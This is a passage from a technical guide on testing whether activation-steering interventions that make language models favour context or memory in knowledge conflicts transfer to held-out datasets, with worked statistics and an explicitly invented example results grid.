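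The developer in the example could choose the strength on spare NQ-Swap items. With several synthetic datasets, the developer could instead leave out each one in turn and choose the strength that works best on the omitted sets. The second rule looks closer to the real task, but it did worse than the first for ordinary training in the image experiments (63.8% against 67.0% on average), mostly because of Colored MNIST. Neither rule is safe in general, so the developer should specify which one the method uses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method without a selection rule incomplete.

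They also repeated their whole study three times with new random choices, including which settings to try, so their error bars include chance variation from the search. The developer can do the same by refitting the direction and strengths on new splits of NQ-Swap.

Evidence is mixed on whether developers can predict transfer from the vectors themselves, without held-out data. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as personality traits and impersonations of public figures. The separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with success (−0.05). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that separation does predict reliability, as does directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences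 and the final vector. The two studies measure separation and success differently, which may explain the disagreement. Until it is resolved, developers can use geometry to choose which vectors to test, but not as a substitute for testing them on held-out data.

### Hold out whole groups

Randomly held-out NQ-Swap items share their construction method, source and style with the items used for fitting, so good results on them show only that the intervention works on similar items. For each dimension that the transfer claim covers, the developer should exclude whole groups of items from fitting and test on those.

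| What changes | Used for fitting | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Construction method | Swapped names | Template sentences; passages written by a language model |
| Kind of natural conflict | None | Real updates; published falsehoods; disputes |
| Subject area | Sport, geography | Medicine, law |
| Prompt wording | One question-and-answer template | Direct questions; unfinished sentences; chat format |
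| Model family | Llama | Qwen and Gemma, with the fitting procedure repeated under frozen rules |

Changing one axis at a time makes a failure easier to explain. For instance, the developer can take facts that were not used in fitting and present each in a swapped passage, a template sentence and a passage written by a language model. Since the facts are the same, any difference in the results comes from the presentation. A final test can change all the axes at once, as real use would.

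Different datasets can contain the same facts. NQ-Swap, Counterfacts and the NQ part of CUB all draw on Natural Questions, so the same question can appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Rotated MNIST had a similar problem because earlier researchers had used the same thousand digits at every angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this a leak of test data and gave each angle its own digits. To avoid such a leak with knowledge conflicts, the developer should divide the facts between fitting and test data before creating any passages.

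The data can also be split by date. For land-use recognition in satellite images, Koh and colleagues train on images from before 2013, choose settings on images from 2013 to 2015, and test on images from 2016 onwards. A developer could likewise fit a trust intervention on older changes of fact and test it on more recent ones, provided the model still remembers the old answers.

The strength of a claim of transfer depends on the number of held-out groups as much as on the number of items. If an intervention works on all four datasets drawn at random from a larger population of datasets, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of that population on which it works is 51% to 100%. With ten successes out of ten, the lower end rises only to 72%. Real benchmarks are not a random sample, so even these intervals are optimistic.

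Testing more models does not make up for testing few datasets. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied steering to 40 datasets covering traits such as sycophancy. The datasets that responded well in Llama-2-7B mostly did so in Qwen-1.5-14B too (rank correlation 0.77), so the second model added less independent evidence than a new set of datasets would have. In Lou and colleagues' results on knowledge conflicts, ParaConflict benefited most from steering towards memory in all four models, but the dataset that benefited most from steering towards context varied between models. A broad claim therefore needs several datasets and several model families.

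### Confirm each model's memory

A passage creates a conflict only if the model remembers a different answer, and items chosen for one model may not meet this condition for another. For the CounterFact items in CUB, Hagström and colleagues selected facts that Pythia-6.9B had memorised and found that every other model knew at least 70% of them. For a model at that minimum, up to 30% of the "conflicting" passages contradict nothing it remembers.

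The tester should ask each unmodified model every question in about five wordings, without a passage, and record its usual answer. The questions must not contain the answer, as "Who makes the Honda Aviator?" does. An item counts as an update if the model consistently gives the old answer, and as a falsehood if it consistently gives the true one. Items that the model answers inconsistently belong in a separate group.

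The selection of test cases must not depend on how the model responds to the passage, since that would remove many of the cases the intervention is supposed to change. Comparisons between models should also include results on the facts that all of them remember.

### Include contexts without a conflict

The test needs questions for which the memorised answer is right, some with a supporting passage, some with an irrelevant passage and some with no passage. Irrelevant paragraphs from the same page as the answer make a harder and more realistic test than random facts. About half of the evidence in DRUID is relevant but insufficient, so a test meant to represent web search also needs a group of questions with such evidence, for which the model may have to say that it can't tell.

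Each group needs enough items to support its own conclusion. The 17 irrelevant passages in CUB's version of DRUID are too few. The tester should run these items at both frozen strengths, because steering towards context and steering towards memory can cause different kinds of damage.

### Compare with more than the unmodified model

Four comparisons are necessary:

- **The unmodified model** gives the baseline, measured again for every prompt wording.
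- **A good prompt** shows whether steering is worth the trouble. The developer should choose it on the fitting data, with as many attempts as the steering strength received.
- **Random directions** show how much any disturbance changes the answers. They must have the same length as the real vector and enter the model at the same place.
- **A refitted version** shows what the method can achieve on the target. The developer fits and tunes it on a separate part of the target data, never on the items used for the final score.

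Bas and Novak's results are a reason to include the prompt. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits, and a simple role-playing prompt for the same model scored 87.9. Steering scored 51.4 on impersonating public figures, while the prompt scored 89.1. They suggest that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but is poor at supplying specific knowledge. If so, steering towards memory will help only with facts the model can recall, which is another reason to check memory first.

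One random direction isn't enough for a control. When Lou and colleagues repeated their random control with ten seeds, the standard deviation of its score ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 points, depending on the model, dataset and source. With a single seed, a small real gain could therefore be mistaken for chance, or the reverse.

The tester also has to check whether the answers are still usable. In Bas and Novak's experiments, the target trait became stronger and then weaker as they increased the steering strength, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering and about 80 under prompting, although the steering average appears to include strengths well above the best one. Their automatic judge treated refusals as missing data. In a test of knowledge conflicts, a refusal or an unreadable reply should count as a failure unless refusing was the right response.

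### Score the source and the response

Source-following and right response need separate scores. The first shows whether the control works, and the second whether using it would help anyone.

Averages can also hide reversals, in which an intervention has the opposite of its intended effect. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of a steering vector on each input separately and found reversals for almost half of the inputs in several datasets. A tester should therefore report the share of answers that an intervention corrects and the share that it makes wrong, as Yu and colleagues do. Reporting changes in the two answers' probabilities would also reveal reversals too small to change the final answer.

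Some of the variation in Tan and colleagues' results came from the format of the answer. They randomised whether the desired answer was A or B, and Yes or No, yet many vectors worked much better for one letter or word than for the other. In a fact-checking test, the tester should therefore report results separately for claims with the verdict True and claims with the verdict False, even if the fitting data contained equal numbers of both.

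The evaluation should report the score for the worst group alongside the average. On the satellite images in WILDS, a model recognised land use with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, and the benchmark ranks models by the lower figure. But when groups are small, the lowest score is partly due to chance. If an intervention is right 70% of the time in each of ten groups, and each group has 100 items, the lowest score will average about 63%. For product reviews, where each of thousands of reviewers is a small group, Koh and colleagues rank the reviewers by the model's accuracy on their reviews and report the tenth percentile. With only a few conflict types, it is simpler to make every group large.

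### Calculate the retained gain

The raw gain on a new dataset depends on the items as well as the intervention. On NQ-Swap, steering Llama towards memory added 19.8 points on questions that Lou and colleagues class as easy and 37.4 points on the hard ones. A dataset with more hard questions could therefore show a larger gain even if the intervention transferred no better. Retained gain, which divides the frozen version's gain by the refitted version's, reduces this problem because both versions answer the same items.

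Tan and colleagues use a similar ratio, called relative steerability. They add a vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, record the average difference between the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, and fit a straight line. The slope is the steerability $s$. For a vector $v_A$ fitted on dataset A and tested on dataset B,

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}.$$

Because the slope covers a range of strengths, this ratio tests the direction without depending on any one strength. Retained gain tests the direction and the frozen strength together. A tester can separate the two by doing one more run with the same direction and the strength retuned on the target. If this recovers most of the loss, the old strength caused most of it.

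Published results rarely include the numbers needed to calculate retained gain. Lou and colleagues report two gains per dataset from steering Llama towards memory, but they don't state whether the larger one came from directions fitted on that dataset. On CounterFact, the gain was 3.2 points in their transfer experiment and 18.4 points in their comparison with control directions. On ParaConflict, the gains were 68.1 and 70.6 points. If the larger gains came from directions fitted on each dataset, the retained gains would be 17% and 96%. However, the control prompts the paper describes come from NQ-Swap, so both gains in each pair may come from directions fitted on NQ-Swap, possibly at different strengths. The two percentages therefore should not be quoted as retained gains.

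MacNoise is the only dataset for which Lou and colleagues report both a transferred gain and a gain they call in-domain. The table shows the transferred gain divided by the in-domain gain, with both gains measured in percentage points.

| Model | Towards memory | Towards context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 / 11.4 = 121% | 7.1 / 5.5 = 129% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 / 3.7 = 162% | 11.0 / 12.9 = 85% |
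| Gemma-2-9B | 32.1 / 31.4 = 102% | 17.4 / 15.2 = 114% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 / 11.3 = 94% | 21.2 / 7.3 = 290% |

Six of the eight ratios exceed 100%, so the mismatch between the two experiments affects all four models. The ratios are compatible with good transfer to MacNoise, but they don't measure it reliably.

A weak refitted version can inflate the ratio even in a well-run test. Bas and Novak varied the number of examples used to build a vector for a vegan persona. With few examples, the vector worked best at low strengths, while larger sets allowed stronger steering. A vector refitted on 150 natural conflicts may therefore be worse than one fitted on thousands of swapped passages. The tester should give the refitted version a similar amount of data and the same number of settings to choose from, or at least state the difference.

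The ratio also means little when refitting hardly helps. If the frozen version gains 2 points and the refitted one gains 2.5, the retained gain is 80%, but both gains could be noise. Tan and colleagues leave out cases where steering has little effect for this reason. A tester can set a minimum refitted gain in advance, such as 10 points, and report only the raw gains when the result falls below it. The raw gains should always be visible, because two losses can also produce a positive ratio. If the frozen version loses 4 points and the refitted one loses 8, the ratio is 50%.

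### Choose the sample size

Suppose the tester wants to know the difference between two versions to within 5 percentage points. If each version answers a separate random sample of $n$ items and both are right about half the time, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}.$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives $n \approx 770$ per version.

Running both versions on the same items usually requires fewer. Let $b$ be the share of answers that the intervention corrects and $c$ the share that it spoils. The gain is $b - c$, and its margin is

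$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the intervention corrects 15% of the answers and spoils 5%, about 290 items are enough for a 5-point margin of error. Inserting blank space into contexts, as Yu and colleagues did, corrected 18.8% and spoiled 15.3%, which would require about 520 items. If an intervention corrects 25% and spoils 25%, the number is back to 770.

These numbers give the precision of an estimate, not the chance of detecting an effect. If the true gain and the margin of error are both 5 points, the result will be statistically significant only about half the time. Raising this to 80% takes about twice as many items, or roughly 1,570 per version with separate samples. Each group needs this many items to support its own conclusion.

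Related items provide less information than the same number of independent items. RAGuard, for example, has up to ten Reddit posts about the same claim. If items come in clusters of $m$ and the outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the tester should divide the number of items by $1 + (m-1)\rho$ to get the effective sample size. With four posts per claim and a correlation of 0.5, 800 posts provide about as much information as 320 independent ones. The tester can get a usable interval for retained gain, which is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, by resampling whole clusters many times and recalculating the ratio each time.

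Large samples are realistic for updates and falsehoods, since HoH has 96,124 questions and RAGuard has 1,812 misleading posts before any check of what the model remembers. Disputes are scarcer, with 253 items in WikiContradict. If an intervention changes a fifth of the answers on those items, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points.

### Keep the labels valid

Contamination is a risk because a model may have learned the test material during training. If it has learned the new fact, it will fail the memory check because it no longer gives the old answer. The check won't show whether the model has seen the altered passages. NQ-Swap applies a procedure published in 2021, so newer models may well have seen its passages and might recognise them. A tester can create fresh swaps with the same procedure and compare the results with those on the public items. A large gap would suggest contamination,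 provided that the facts in the fresh items are as familiar to the model as those in the public ones.

Some labels expire. A question such as "Who holds the World Cup?" needs a link to the evidence and the date someone confirmed the answer. Before testing a new model, the tester has to repeat the memory check and the fact check, then sort the items again. For example, once a model has learned about Spain's victory, the 2026 report belongs with the supporting passages.

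Two people should independently label each natural conflict, with "disputed" and "can't tell" among the options. The tester should exclude items the two label differently from the main score for updates and falsehoods, but can score those items separately under each person's labels to see whether the conclusion changes.

Random labelling errors make gains look smaller. Suppose the model always chooses one of two answers, and a share $e$ of the labels names the wrong one, regardless of what the model does. If its true accuracy is $a$, the measured accuracy is

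$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a.$$

If 12% of labels are wrong at random, a true gain of 10 points appears as 7.6, because an error rate of $e$ multiplies the gain by $1-2e$. This factor cancels in the retained gain, which is a ratio, so random errors make it noisier but don't change it on average. Errors that favour one source do not cancel. For example, an annotator who believes most newspaper articles would make steering towards context look better than it is.

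### Reading a results grid

**All the numbers in the next two tables are invented.** They show possible results for the developer's direction in Llama-3.1-8B, with 800 independent items per group. The first table gives the percentage of items on which the model follows the source the judge named. It leaves out the retained gain where refitting adds less than 10 points.

| Held-out group | Named source | Unmodified | Best prompt | Random directions | Frozen | Refitted | Retained gain |
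|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New swapped passages | Context | 52 | 63 | 52 | 74 | 75 | 96% |
| New swapped passages | Memory | 34 | 44 | 35 | 60 | 61 | 96% |
| Model-written falsehoods | Context | 66 | 75 | 66 | 81 | 84 | 83% |
| Model-written falsehoods | Memory | 25 | 36 | 24 | 48 | 54 | 79% |
| Real updates | Context | 88 | 92 | 88 | 91 | 92 | – |
| Real updates | Memory | 8 | 21 | 8 | 23 | 41 | 45% |
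| Published falsehoods | Context | 36 | 50 | 37 | 53 | 57 | 81% |
| Published falsehoods | Memory | 58 | 67 | 57 | 62 | 74 | 25% |
| **Average** | | 45.9 | 56.0 | 45.9 | 61.5 | 67.3 | 73% |

The second table gives the percentage of right responses at each frozen strength.

| Context | Right response | Unmodified | Steered towards context | Steered towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real update | Passage's answer | 88 | 91 | 71 |
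| Published falsehood | Memorised answer | 58 | 41 | 62 |
| Supporting passage | The answer both sources give | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| Irrelevant passage | Memorised answer | 81 | 69 | 84 |
| No passage | Memorised answer | 97 | 95 | 88 |

If two versions differ on a fifth of their answers, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 3 points. The developer could conclude that the direction transfers from swapped passages to falsehoods written by a language model, because on those falsehoods it retains 79% to 83% of the gain from refitting and clearly beats both the prompt and the random directions.

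The grid does not support the claim about natural conflicts, although the average retained gain of 73% is above the 70% threshold. Steering towards memory matters most when a passage is false, and on published falsehoods the frozen version keeps only 25% of the refitted gain. The 95% interval is roughly 5% to 45% if the errors in the two gains are treated as independent. The prompt also does better than the frozen version (67% against 62%). On real updates, following the context was already so common that the test can't show whether steering towards context transfers.

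Refitting raises the score on published falsehoods to 74%, so the method can work on them. The frozen direction or its strength may be wrong for real text. Retuning only the strength would help the developer find out which.

The second table also shows that the intervention can't be left on all the time. Steering towards context lowers scores by 12 points on irrelevant passages, and steering towards memory lowers them by 9 points when there is no passage, both well over the 3-point limit. The developer could use it only after a separate detector has found a conflict, and would have to test that detector too. The results cover only one model and don't show how steering would affect Qwen or Gemma. They also include no disputes, so they can't show whether steering makes a model less likely to report both sides.
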